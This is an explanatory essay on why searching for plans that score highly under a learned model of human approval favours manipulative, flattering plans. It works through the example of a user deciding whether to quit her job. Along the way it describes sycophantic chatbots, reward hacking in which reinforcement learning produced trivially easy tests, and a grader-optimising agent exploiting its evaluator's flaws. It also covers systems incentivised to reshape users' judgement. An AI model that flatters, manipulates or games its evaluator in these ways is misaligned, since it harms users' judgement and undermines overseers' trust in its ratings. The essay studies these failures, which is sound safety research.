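# Manipulative plans as adversarial examples against learned models of human approval

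## Scoring plans with a model of a person's approval

An approval model is a machine-learning model that predicts how highly a person would rate an answer or a plan. Developers train it on ratings people have already given, then use its predictions where asking a person every time would be too slow or expensive. Its best-known use is in training chat assistants, where it supplies the training signal and is called a reward model. Developers now also use other signals, such as synthetic data generated from written principles, but human feedback still plays a central part, according to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude.

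An AI system can use the same kind of model to choose among plans. It drafts many candidates, scores each one with the approval model, and recommends the plan with the highest score. This proxy score stands in for the plan's intended value, which is how good the plan is by the person's own well-informed judgement, uninfluenced by the plan itself. The system needs a proxy because nobody can measure intended value directly. According to one argument in AI safety, a strong enough search for high scores will turn up plans that the model overrates, and plans that mislead or change the person are natural examples.

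### Ana's month

Suppose Ana is unhappy at work and asks an AI adviser for a month-long plan to help her decide whether to leave. The adviser drafts candidate plans and picks the one that an approval model predicts she will rate highest at the end of the month.

One candidate plan is honest. Ana writes down what she dislikes about the job and what she would miss, and works out how long her savings would last. She asks her manager whether the role could change, applies for two other jobs to see what is available, and has dinner with the two friends who think leaving would be a mistake. Some of those evenings are uncomfortable. She may end the month with mixed feelings about her decision, and she gives the plan a decent rating.

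Another candidate plan flatters Ana. It sends her a message every morning about how far she has outgrown her colleagues, and its exercises ask her to record only slights at work. It recommends some distance from the two friends who disagree, on the grounds that they are anxious people, and fills her free evenings with a former colleague who quit last year and loves it. By the end Ana feels certain and well understood, and she gives an excellent rating. This plan is manipulative because it gains approval by exploiting her weaknesses and does not serve her. It is also a reshaping plan because it changes her beliefs and feelings until she approves. None of its statements has to be false. Leaving may even be the right choice for Ana, but nothing in the month tested whether it is.

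Ana is fictional, but real people also rate advice this way. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers set the chatbot either to endorse the person's conduct or to disapprove of it. People who received endorsement were about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Across this and two related experiments, participants still rated the endorsing replies roughly 9 to 15% higher in quality. Those replies also mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which is a milder form of steering Ana away from her friends. The participants had only one short conversation, while Ana receives daily messages for a month, so the size of the effect on her is unknown.

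Sharma and colleagues found similar evidence in the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that Claude users chose to leave. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than the baseline rate in conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, value judgements or actions. Where the transcript showed that a distortion had actually happened, the thumbs-up rate stayed above the baseline if users had adopted a false belief, but fell well below it if they had acted against their own values or judgement, often with signs of regret. This is roughly what one would expect if people's ratings reflect only the harm they have noticed. The data cannot show how the same users would have rated a different reply.

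### From ratings to a score

Developers usually collect comparisons, since people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed hired raters Reddit posts, each with two summaries, and asked which summary was better. The published dataset holds 64,832 such choices. The researchers then took a language model, added an output layer that returns a single number, and trained it so that the preferred summary tended to get the higher number.

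The rule that links numbers to choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If plan A has score a and plan B has score b, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

If the approval model scores Ana's honest plan 1.0 and the flattering plan 2.5, the difference is 1.5, and the model predicts that she would prefer the flattering plan 1/(1 + e^−1.5), or about 82%, of the time. The training loss for each recorded choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that choice. In this example, the loss is about 0.2 if the rater chose the flattering plan and about 1.7 if the rater chose the honest one. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total loss over all the recorded comparisons.

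The formula uses only the difference between scores, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Scores of 101.0 and 102.5 would give the same 82%. A score of 2.5 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other plans for the same request, and doesn't by itself show whether a plan is good. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero, which gives the numbers a reference point but no absolute meaning.

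*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) measured how often its models of human approval agreed with human choices held back from training. The largest model agreed 79.5% of the time on summaries and 71.5% on the helpfulness of an assistant's replies. Much of the models' disagreement with human choices may come from people disagreeing with one another. In the work of Stiennon and colleagues, raters agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%.

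Random disagreement between an approval model and people is less worrying than a consistent bias. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to improve existing summaries, then checked whether the approval model preferred the improved versions. When the edit made the summary longer, the larger of their two models preferred it 89.2% of the time, compared with 88.6% for human judges. When the edit made it shorter, the model preferred it 66.0% of the time, compared with 76.2% for human judges. The model therefore undervalued improvements that shortened a summary, so a search for high scores would tend to favour longer summaries.

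The Bradley-Terry rule assumes one score per answer, whoever is rating. Raters differ in their values and expertise, so Ana's predicted rating may mostly reflect people unlike her. The rule can also misstate the odds between similar options. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million public votes between chatbots and found that votes between two versions of one chatbot were 1.37 times as decisive as the rule predicts, so that a predicted 70% win rate becomes about 76%. They only hypothesise that the same is true of reward models. If it is, it would matter to someone who uses the gap between two scores to measure how much better one plan is, and less to a system that just picks the plan with the highest score.

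### Searching for a high score

The simplest way to use the approval model is best-of-n, in which the adviser drafts n plans independently, the model scores them all, and the highest-scoring plan is selected. This leaves the drafting system unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts the system's parameters over many rounds so that high-scoring plans become more likely.

Reinforcement learning can carry a system a long way from where it began, so developers usually subtract a penalty for distance. The quantity to maximise becomes

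proxy score − β × ln(probability of the plan now / probability of the plan at the start),

where β sets how heavily distance counts. The average of that logarithm over the plans the new system produces is the KL divergence, in units called nats. If a system now gives every plan it produces twice the probability that it gave before, it has moved by ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the system from collapsing onto a single style of answer, and it keeps the answers close to the kind the approval model saw in training. The team behind the assistant InstructGPT used it too, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), to reduce overoptimization, the stage at which the proxy score keeps rising while true quality falls.

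Best-of-n has no explicit penalty, but its distance from the start follows from n alone:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

To derive the formula, we rank every plan the adviser might draft by proxy score and let u be a plan's position in the ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. A single draft is equally likely to fall at any position, while the best of n drafts has density n·u^(n−1) at position u. Selection therefore multiplies the probability of a plan at that position by n·u^(n−1), and the logarithm of this factor is ln n + (n − 1)·ln u. The average of ln u over winning plans is −1/n, so the average logarithm is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

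For n = 1,000, ln n is 6.908 and (n − 1)/n is 0.999, so the distance is about 5.9 nats. For n = 32 it is about 2.5 nats. The distance grows slowly with n. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used best-of-n with up to 60,000 drafts and reached only about 10 nats.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a system that can produce only two outputs, with equal probability. This system cannot move further than ln 2, about 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as the number of draws increases. The bound is close to exact when the system is unlikely to draw the same output twice. With a thousand drafts, every plan's probability should be well below one in a million. A month-long plan of several hundred words will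 normally meet this condition.

KL divergence is a fair measure of search pressure within one method but a poor one for comparing methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect on quality.

### Inputs that make a model err

The idea of an adversarial example comes from image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took photographs that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a chosen wrong label. They found changes that a person could hardly see, and the network labelled every altered photograph shown in the paper as an ostrich.

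This result depends on the search. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to images of handwritten digits until a person could barely read them, and the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Far smaller distortions, chosen to cause errors, brought its accuracy to zero. They described the altered images as lying in low-probability pockets that random sampling around an image rarely hits but optimisation finds easily. Many of these images also caused errors in networks trained separately on different data, so the flaw was not specific to one training run.

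*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the effect to many small changes adding up. Suppose a model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and sums the results. If each pixel value shifts by 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, in whichever direction raises the sum, no single pixel visibly changes. But with 100,000 pixel values and an average weight size of 0.01, the sum rises by 7. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like one for the same method to work. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers.

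### When the input is a plan

Anyone can check that an altered photograph of a bus still shows a bus. But Ana's plan has no unaltered original, and nobody can look up its correct score, so its proxy score has to be judged against its intended value. A plan is overrated when its proxy score is far above its intended value, and an overrated plan is an adversarial example when search has selected it for that error.

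There is also no attacker, since the adviser's developers want it to help Ana, whereas Szegedy and colleagues set out to break their network. But selecting plans for high scores can still favor those the model overrates, as an attacker would, which is why Eisenstein and colleagues call this kind of selection "semi-adversarial". The comparison is weaker for best-of-n, which samples at random and may miss rare failures when n is small. Reinforcement learning is closer to the image attack, because each round builds on whatever scored well in the last.

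The largest difference from adversarial images, which can't change what the pictured object is, is that a plan can change the judgment the model is predicting. For example, a month of flattery can change how Ana rates that month. A flattering plan can therefore score highest in two ways. The model may wrongly predict a high rating for a plan Ana would find creepy, or it may correctly predict a high rating that she would give because the plan had manipulated her. More and better rating data would reduce the first problem but not the second, which counts as an error only because the score is supposed to stand in for intended value.

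Someone deciding whether to let the adviser run therefore has to decide how many drafts it can search before the flattering plan wins under this approval model. That depends partly on how likely the search is to include such a plan. If the adviser drafts one once in 500 attempts, four drafts will include at least one less than 1% of the time, and a thousand drafts will include at least one about 86% of the time. Whether it then wins depends on how the model scores it against the honest drafts.

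Sharma and colleagues tested a version of this with an approval model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out replies that take over a user's judgement, sampled 32 replies to each, and used the model to select one. Selecting from more replies, up to all 32, did not change the share of such replies much. This is mildly reassuring for searches of that strength (2.5 nats) over single chat replies. But the model also did not reliably select against these replies, and a month-long plan gives a search far more room to find ways to influence the person who will do the rating.

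## How selection favours plans the model overrates

A plan can get the highest score because it is good, because the approval model overrates it, or both. The adviser sees only the score, so choosing the highest one favours overrated plans as well as good ones, even if the model is right on average about each plan. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect in the context of business decisions, where analysts estimate the value of several options and a manager takes the one with the highest estimate.

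### The optimizer's curse

Their simplest example has three options, each with a true value of zero. Each estimate has a random error drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is correct on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so a manager who picks that option and believes its estimate will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. The average disappointment rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

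Ben-Haim (2019) gives the general proof in a few lines in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. Here, "the pick" is the option with the highest estimate, and "the best" is the option with the highest true value.

1. The pick's estimate minus the pick's true value is at least the pick's estimate minus the best's true value, because no option has a higher true value than the best.
2. That is at least the best's estimate minus the best's true value, because no option has a higher estimate than the pick.
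3. Now average over all the ways the errors could fall. The best option is the same one every time and its estimate is right on average, so the quantity in step 2 averages zero.

On average, the chosen plan's estimated value is therefore at least as high as its true value. The proof requires only that each plan's estimate be right on average, so the errors need not be independent or follow a bell curve.

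The size of the disappointment depends on how far apart the true values are, and three equal options are close to the worst case. If the true values are −1, 0 and 1, the manager picks the best option 73% of the time and the average disappointment falls to 0.54. (Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the original paper's figure of 0.22, which came from a faulty simulation.) With true values of −3, 0 and 3, it falls to 0.07. Shared errors also matter less. If the approval model overrates all of Ana's candidate plans by the same amount, the same plan still wins.

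### Best of ten, a thousand and a million

Ana's candidate plans do differ in quality, so some of the gain from searching is real. To see how much, suppose the drafts' intended values are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the approval model's error is independent of them and normally distributed with variance 0.25. This model is fairly good, since it would choose the better of two random drafts about 85% of the time.

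The proxy score is intended value plus error, so its variance is 1.25. For normal quantities like these, the average intended value among plans with proxy score s is

s × (variance of value) / (variance of value + variance of error) = s × 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 × s.

So a fifth of any apparent gain is error. Gao and colleagues apply the same formula to reward models and interpret it to mean that search effort splits between real quality and noise in proportion to the variance of each.

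The last quantity needed is the average highest score. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* puts the average maximum of ten normal draws at 1.54 standard deviations. For larger n, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* approximates it as (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)^4, which is about 3.24 standard deviations for a thousand draws and 4.87 for a million. Multiplying these figures by the standard deviation of the score, √1.25 or about 1.118, gives the winner's average score.

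| Drafts compared | Winner's proxy score | Winner's intended value | Error | Value a perfect model would find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 0.34 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.44 | 4.35 | 1.09 | 4.9 |

Going from ten drafts to a million triples both the error in the winning score and the winner's intended value. The noise reduces the intended value of Ana's chosen plan by only about a tenth, compared with the plan a perfect model would have found. She also runs little risk of choosing a bad plan. Among plans that score 3.62, intended value averages 2.90 with a standard deviation of about 0.45, so the chance that such a plan is worse than the average draft is less than one in a billion.

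Ordinary noise therefore makes the winner look better than it is without making it harmful, and under these assumptions more search always helps. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, however, true quality eventually fell as the proxy score rose. Ordinary noise can't cause that, so they concluded that the reward models must have been making another kind of error.

### Correcting the score

Smith and Winkler propose correcting for this by treating each estimate as noisy evidence. Before looking at the estimates, the analyst writes down how widely true values are likely to vary and how noisy the estimates are. The analyst then uses Bayes' rule to calculate an expected true value from each estimate and ranks the options by those values. In Ana's case, this means multiplying every score by 0.8. An adviser that compares a thousand drafts then expects 2.90 from the winner, which matches the winner's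 average true value.

The correction works when its assumptions hold. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, study the same problem in online experiments, where a company launches the changes that tested best and then overestimates their effect. For the 2026 version, they simulated 10,000 experiments and kept only those with statistically significant results. The raw estimates were too high on average, but the corrected ones were not, however strict the cut-off, provided the correction used the true spread of effects.

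If all the scores are equally noisy, the correction lowers expectations without changing the ranking. It can change the choice when some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose the approval model was trained on many ratings of ordinary plans but few of unusual ones, and its error variance is 0.25 on ordinary plans and 1 on unusual ones. An ordinary plan with a score of 2.0 then has an expected value of 1.6, while an unusual plan with a score of 2.5 has an expected value of 1.25. A corrected adviser therefore recommends the ordinary plan despite its lower score.

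All of this depends on knowing the variances. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay, calls the Bayesian solution "rather straightforward", but commenters asked which prior (the assumed spread of true values) to use, and Ben-Haim raises the same question. Mudd and colleagues warn that Bayesian estimates are sensitive to the choice of prior, arguably more so after selection.

A wrong assumption does more damage the more plans the adviser drafts. Suppose the developers overlook the difference between the two kinds of plan and multiply every score by 0.8. The adviser drafts a thousand plans of each kind. The best ordinary plan has an average corrected score of 2.90 and is worth 2.90 on average. The best unusual plan has an average corrected score of 3.67 but is worth only 2.29. The adviser will usually recommend the unusual plan, because the search now selects for mistakes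 in the correction, and Ana will be about 0.6 worse off than with the ordinary one. The loss would be about 0.3 with ten drafts of each kind and about 0.9 with a million.

Demski (2019) argues in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that developers can catch only some of the model's errors by comparing its scores with outcomes. The comparison exposes errors that recur often, which include most ordinary noise. It misses errors in extreme scores that almost never occur, and a hard search favours those scores. *AISC team report*, by a group studying milder forms of optimisation, adds that the best-looking actions usually lie away from the places where designers have plenty of data about true value. The correction then relies most on the prior where there is least evidence to support it.

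Demski was responding to Stuart Armstrong's more optimistic view that no problem remains if a system properly accounts for all its uncertainty. That may be true, but any prior someone can actually write down will be simpler than the world it describes, so Demski concludes that representing uncertainty, however carefully, justifies only a limited amount of search. This seems right for a search over millions of plans, but it is a much weaker reason to worry about an adviser that compares ten.

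Another way to avoid the curse is to get a fresh estimate of the winning plan, since the curse arises when the same data both select an option and evaluate it. The estimate has to come from a source other than the approval model, which would give the same plan the same score with the same error.

### When a high score is the goal

In the cases so far, the adviser drafted its plans without regard to the approval model, and some scored too well by accident. Since 2022, AI safety researchers have also debated an argument about systems whose goal is a high output from an evaluator, a design usually called grader optimisation. Critics of the design say that such a system itself looks for the evaluator's errors, because an error in its favour serves its goal as well as real quality does.

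They illustrate this with a thought experiment about a mother whose son has been misbehaving at school. She can make him care about working hard and behaving well, or about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well. The second option makes him the "evaluation-child". He chooses his plan for the day using a mental model of his mother. For each plan he considers, the model predicts the consequences, rates the plan for hard work and for good behaviour, and adds the two ratings. He picks the plan with the highest total.

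At first he studies and behaves, just as he would if he cared about the work. As he gets to know his mother better, he learns that she has a crush on the gym teacher, and that his model of her gives slightly higher ratings to days he spends near the gym, so he works a little less and spends a little more time there. Later, when he is much smarter, he studies how the model arrives at its ratings. He finds that if he writes certain strange marks on an unused blackboard and tilts his head at a particular angle, the model returns ten million, where a good day used to get an eight or a nine. Because his goal is a high rating from the model, he has no reason to prefer the good day.

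He never tampers with his mother, and his model of her could be a calculation with no real person behind it. The argument is also about what a system is trying to achieve. Developers can use grades to train a system without high grades becoming its goal.

The story goes beyond the optimizer's curse in how the candidates arise. In the calculation with a thousand drafts, the error's share stayed at a fifth because value and error varied independently and the drafting took no account of either. The evaluation-child can choose whether to work on value or error. If an hour on the blackboard raises the grade more than a week of homework, nearly all the gain will be error. Likewise, an adviser that merely samples plans might rarely draft the flattering month for Ana, but one that aimed to raise her predicted approval, and understood how the model predicts it, could draft that month on purpose.

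This argument is about capable systems and isn't based on a measurement. Gao and colleagues did not expect their 2022 experiments to capture this behaviour, because their models were too weak to work out adversarial strategies. They thought later models might be able to, and that the smooth trends they had measured might then break down.

### A few plans and all plans

People often choose between plans by how good they seem, and this rarely ends in disaster. Someone who thinks of three ways to spend a day with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is only slightly exposed to the optimizer's curse, because there are few options, they come from ordinary experience, and nobody designed them to sound more fun than they are. A researcher choosing between three projects might wrongly reject one because they were in a bad mood when they considered it, but the result would perhaps be a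 less productive month.

At the other extreme is a system that takes the maximum over all possible plans. Considering an extra plan can do great harm if the evaluator badly overrates it, because the system may then choose it over a better one. The case for treating this system as the ideal that a limited planner falls short of is that it can reject any extra plan that is worse. This reasoning works with independent noise, as the table above shows, but it relies on the evaluator to score worse plans lower.

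A search over all plans would have to consider every such plan. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^2,000 texts of 500 words, most of them gibberish. The average maximum of n normal draws is at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations, which for that many texts is about 96. Taken literally, the formulas could then give Ana a month worth about 86 on a scale where the best of a million ordinary drafts is worth 4.35. No month is that good. If the best possible month were worth 10, any score above 10 would have to contain error. Well before that point, the bell curve no longer describes the scores, and what matters is how the model scores texts unlike any it learned from. The photographs that a network labelled as ostriches show that image classifiers do badly at the equivalent task.

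No real system searches 10^2,000 texts one by one. The relevance of the extreme case depends on how close a more directed search, such as reinforcement learning or deliberate reasoning about the evaluator, can get to it without trying every text.

### What the argument needs

The plan space has to be large. Even critics of grader optimisation accept that a system choosing from a few actions should cause little trouble of this kind. They start to worry once a single action can be something like a few paragraphs of English, about the length of the advice Ana would receive.

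In the normal example, more search always helped, but it can hurt if a few rare plans have very large errors. A penalty on KL divergence may not prevent this when the errors are heavy-tailed. More search can also hurt without random error if the score leaves out something that matters. Neth gives an example in *Against Proxy Optimization* that can be adapted to Ana's case. Suppose two things matter equally about her month: how good it feels (x) and how much she learns about the decision (y). Time is limited, so 2^x + 2^y can't exceed 20. The approval model scores only x. Starting from a plan with 3 of each, worth 6 in total, the search pushes x up to 4.25 and y down to 0, and the total falls to 4.25. Starting from a plan with 2 of each, worth 4, the search ends in the same place, and Ana is slightly better off than before.

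The harm therefore depends on where the search starts and how low the neglected quantity can fall. Neth makes this point in response to an earlier theorem that seemed to show that maximising an incomplete measure always ends badly. The theorem guarantees a loss only if something the measure ignores can fall far enough. In Ana's case it probably can, because the flattering month leaves her worse off than if it had taught her nothing.

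The evaluator must also have errors that the system can find. One critic's personal estimate is that there is about a 95% chance nobody will train a grader secure against a system as capable as the grader. An opponent replied that a grader only has to be robust enough that the particular system searching against it can't exploit its remaining flaws. Both could be right about systems of different strength.

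Someone else objected that the argument is too broad. A grader could give 1 to a single plan, sitting on a chair and chewing gum in one exactly specified way, and 0 to everything else. However strongly a system maximised that grade, it would only sit and chew gum. The critics conceded that a plan can't fool a grader if people write the acceptable plans into it in advance. They narrowed their claim to cases where the system is supposed to find a plan that people could not have specified themselves.

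The concession is useful in practice. If a careers counsellor approved 20 plans for people in Ana's position and the adviser chose among those, the worst outcome would be the least suitable of 20 decent plans. If all 20 were equally good for her, the chosen plan would look about 0.93 better than it was, on the same scale as before, but she would lose nothing. However, she would get only a plan the counsellor had already thought of, and the usual reason to search is to find a better one.

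Lists of templates fall between the two. The adviser fills in a template's blanks, such as whom to see and what to write each morning, and each blank restores some of the search space that the list removed. A template with ten blanks and ten possible entries for each has ten billion versions, and the counsellor will have read almost none of them.

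## Which plans are overrated, and why those that change the person are among them

A plan can score too high because the approval model predicts Ana's rating wrongly, because the plan misleads her, or because it changes how she judges. More rating data would mainly correct the wrong predictions.

### Three overrated plans

Suppose one candidate plan gives Ana a forty-page workbook with two hours of exercises every evening. The approval model was trained on the judgments of people who compared plans on a screen, where thoroughness looks impressive, so it predicts that she will rate the month 9 out of 10. Ana gives up in the first week and rates it 3. Ratings from people who had used such workbooks would correct this error.

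Another plan is to tell Ana that her savings would last eleven months, leaving out the health insurance and pension contributions that her employer now covers. With those included, her savings would last only seven. She finishes the month reassured and rates the plan 9, as the model predicted. She wants the same things as before, and she would rate the plan much lower if someone showed her the full budget.

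Ana also gives the month of flattery a 9, as the model predicted. But she might not lower that rating even if she knew the adviser's whole design, because after thirty mornings of praise she counts slights she used to shrug off and trusts her friends less than she did.

The line between misleading Ana and changing her is blurred, because one false belief can affect how she interprets everything she learns afterwards. A rough test is to tell her everything and ask again. Anthropic describes a similar case in its summary of the research on Claude conversations. A person is deciding whether to quit a job, and the assistant either gives them wrong ideas about their suitability for other roles or leads them to put titles and pay above the creative work they actually value. Correct information would fix the wrong ideas more easily than the new priorities.

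Sharma and colleagues found signs of both kinds of harm in a study of 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. In 0.048% of conversations, there were signs that a user had adopted a false belief, and in 0.018%, signs that a user had acted against their own values. People who had sent relatives or romantic interests a message that Claude drafted often regretted it at once. Most of those who had adopted false beliefs kept them. The true rates are probably higher, since the researchers could see only what a user revealed within a single conversation.

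### When the rating is taken

Whether the approval model is wrong to give the flattering month a 9 depends on which of Ana's ratings it is meant to predict. If it is meant to predict her rating on day thirty, the 9 is accurate, and the mistake was choosing that rating as the target. The month is then an adversarial example only relative to the value the rating was intended to measure. If the model is meant to predict what Ana would say on day one, after an honest description of what the thirty mornings would do to her, the 9 is a prediction error, because she would presumably refuse.

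*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this problem by extending the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions so that the system's actions can change how the person evaluates outcomes. In its main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates each exposure at −100, but the first one turns him into a believer, who rates each further exposure at +100. Doing nothing scores 0. If Bob rates every step as it happens, one exposure totals −100, two total 0 and three total +100, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead does best by converting him. If only Bob's final view counts, one exposure is enough, because he is already a believer when he gives his rating. If only his initial view counts, the system leaves him alone.

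The same thing can happen to Ana gradually. Suppose she finds the morning messages creepy and rates each of the first five evenings −2, then warms to them and rates every later evening 3. The honest plan earns 1 each evening. After twelve evenings the honest plan is ahead by 12 to 11, after thirteen the flattering plan leads by 14 to 13, and after thirty it leads by 65 to 30. Influence of this kind lowers ratings at first and then raises them every evening, so a longer plan has more time to make up the early loss. Carroll and colleagues proved a version of this for a simplified setting with two possible states of mind, predictable effects and a change that can't be reversed. If the person's long-run average rating after the change would be higher than any plan could achieve without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change. The theorem applies only loosely to Ana,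 because her friends might change her mind back.

Shorter plans aren't always safer. A system that looks only one step ahead always serves clickbait, because clickbait raises a reader's rating today and erodes their trust later. A system that looks further ahead may not serve it.

| When approval is read | Likely verdict on the flattering month | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Day one, from an honest description | Low | Holds Ana to her starting views, even if she later changes her mind for good reasons |
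| Every evening, added up | Low for a short plan, high for a month | Rewards early influence that pays off later |
| Day thirty | High | Rewards any change that ends in approval |
| By Ana as she would have become without an adviser | Probably low | Gives no credit for helping her judge better than she would have alone |

Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules of this kind. Each either rewarded influence that people might not want or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the only acceptable choice.

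Measuring approval on day one looks like the obvious remedy, and one training method comes close to it. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) had an overseer rate each action by how useful it looked for the future, and kept the action's actual consequences out of the training signal. They proved, in a causal model of training, that the system then has no incentive to influence later situations or ratings. In a coding task where a system writes tests and then a program that has to pass them, ordinary reinforcement learning produced trivially easy tests. MONA avoided this, and its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

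For Ana, this would remove the reward for softening her up over thirty mornings, because no later rating would count. A plan could still gain approval by misleading whoever rates it on day one. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit and give the example of a system that makes a human rater think an action will turn out well.

Relying on an early reading of a person's values also does more harm as time passes. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) simulated populations in which each person has an assistant that pulls them towards its stored picture of their values. When the strength of that pull stayed fixed, people could get stuck with values that no longer suited their circumstances. If Ana starts out afraid of uncertainty, an adviser that always uses her initial judgement would give a low rating to a month that taught her she copes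 with uncertainty rather well.

An assistant can even steer someone away from the judgement it relies on. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but becoming one would make him hate being one. An assistant that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even though he is unhappy.

### What counts as manipulation

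The honest month changes Ana too. Dinner with the two sceptical friends may alter what she wants, and she may be glad that it did. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects evidence from psychology that people form many of their preferences as they go. They often value an option more after choosing it, and they favour a medical treatment more when a doctor describes it by survival rates than by death rates. Even asking Ana what she wants can affect her answer. Defining intended value therefore requires deciding which influences to discount, and that decision can't be derived from rating data, however much there is.

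Bob's ratings alone also can't show whether the influence on him was bad. Carroll and colleagues point out that he would give the same ratings if he had disliked his first music lessons and later come to love playing, and in that case the teacher's influence seems desirable.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, organise the attempts at a definition around incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Each is open to dispute:

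- Incentives: a system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. An incentive need not lead to manipulation, and an untrained system could, very rarely, manipulate someone by chance.
- Intent: one philosophical account requires the manipulator to intend the influence, while another requires only a goal and recklessness about the means. For AI systems, researchers have proposed tests of whether a system plans around its effects on people, but applying them usually requires knowledge of the system's internal workings.
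- Covertness: a person who doesn't notice an attempt to influence them can't resist it. But asking people whether they noticed can prompt them to say yes, and even designers may not know how a complex system affects its users.
- Harm: a standard comparison is with how the person would have fared otherwise. Changing the default on an organ-donor form exploits inertia, and many people think the result is good.

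Anyone deciding whether to search against an approval model can leave intent out of the definition of manipulation, because the flattering month affects Ana the same way whether a system designed it or drew it by chance. A plan is manipulative if it gains her approval by misleading her or exploiting her weaknesses instead of serving her. Covertness is harder to drop entirely. Anthropic stresses that many users in its data actively asked for verdicts such as "am I wrong?" and accepted the answers with little resistance. If Ana asks for encouragement and gets thirty days of it, nothing is hidden from her, so the case for calling the plan manipulative rests on what the encouragement does to her judgement.

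### Why a search might favour these plans

Ana's rating on day thirty depends on how the month went and on Ana herself. A search for high ratings can therefore improve the month or change Ana, and nothing in the score favours improving the month. In *User maximization* (2016), the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky considers an AI told to maximise the probability that it carries out the user's instructions. If the instructions are a variable in the formula it maximises, the AI can raise the probability by getting the user to give easier ones. Preventing this requires holding the instructions constant, outside the formula, much as reading approval on day one holds the judge constant.

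Manipulation also transfers between tasks. Telling people they were right all along works for a job choice, a house purchase or a medical decision, whereas good advice about the job is little help with the other two. Sharma and colleagues found that validating what users already believed was the most common mechanism in conversations likely to distort their picture of reality, and that fabrication was rare. Claude used the same emphatic confirmation with people who believed government agencies were stalking them and with people who believed they were prophets. These were flagged conversations, not the output of a search over plans, but they suggest that a drafting system need not find a new trick for each person.

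The approval model's training data come from the same fallible judgement. Raters usually compare answers after reading them, which Carroll and colleagues liken to measuring approval at the end. Training on such comparisons can reward flattery, an air of authority or the omission of awkward facts. This argument is weaker for a month-long plan than for a single reply, because hired raters typically spend a few minutes reading other people's exchanges and have not experienced a month of daily praise themselves. A model trained on their choices has to extrapolate to such a plan, and could score it too low as easily as too high.

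Stuart Armstrong's 2014 essay *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* considers how far such a search could go. In its thought experiment, an evil superintelligent AI can act only by proposing future worlds, which people inspect and accept or reject. It designs a "siren world", which looks irresistible but hides terrible suffering in details the inspectors never examine. Armstrong then argues that the same thing can happen without the AI, because if a siren world is possible, a search through all possible worlds will eventually find it.

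Siren worlds may be rarer than truly good ones, because each has to contain both the suffering and the machinery that conceals it. Armstrong is therefore more concerned about "marketing worlds", which are the worlds that do best under inspection and need not hide anything terrible. A truly good world can do worse under inspection because its people would not spend their days announcing their happiness to a possible observer. Adding an automatic filter and then a human inspector does not remove the problem, because the search then selects for worlds that pass both.

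A commenter on the essay doubted that marketing worlds were plausible, because the things people value tend to come together. For example, a search for a fast, efficient car won't produce one shaped like a brick, even if nobody mentions aerodynamics. Armstrong replied that wherever real liberty conflicts with the appearance of liberty, a search for appearances will select the appearance. The commenter is probably right about modest searches, because most months that Ana would enjoy are also fairly good for her. But the flattering month is a small marketing world, and it does well because it is designed around how it will look to her at the end.

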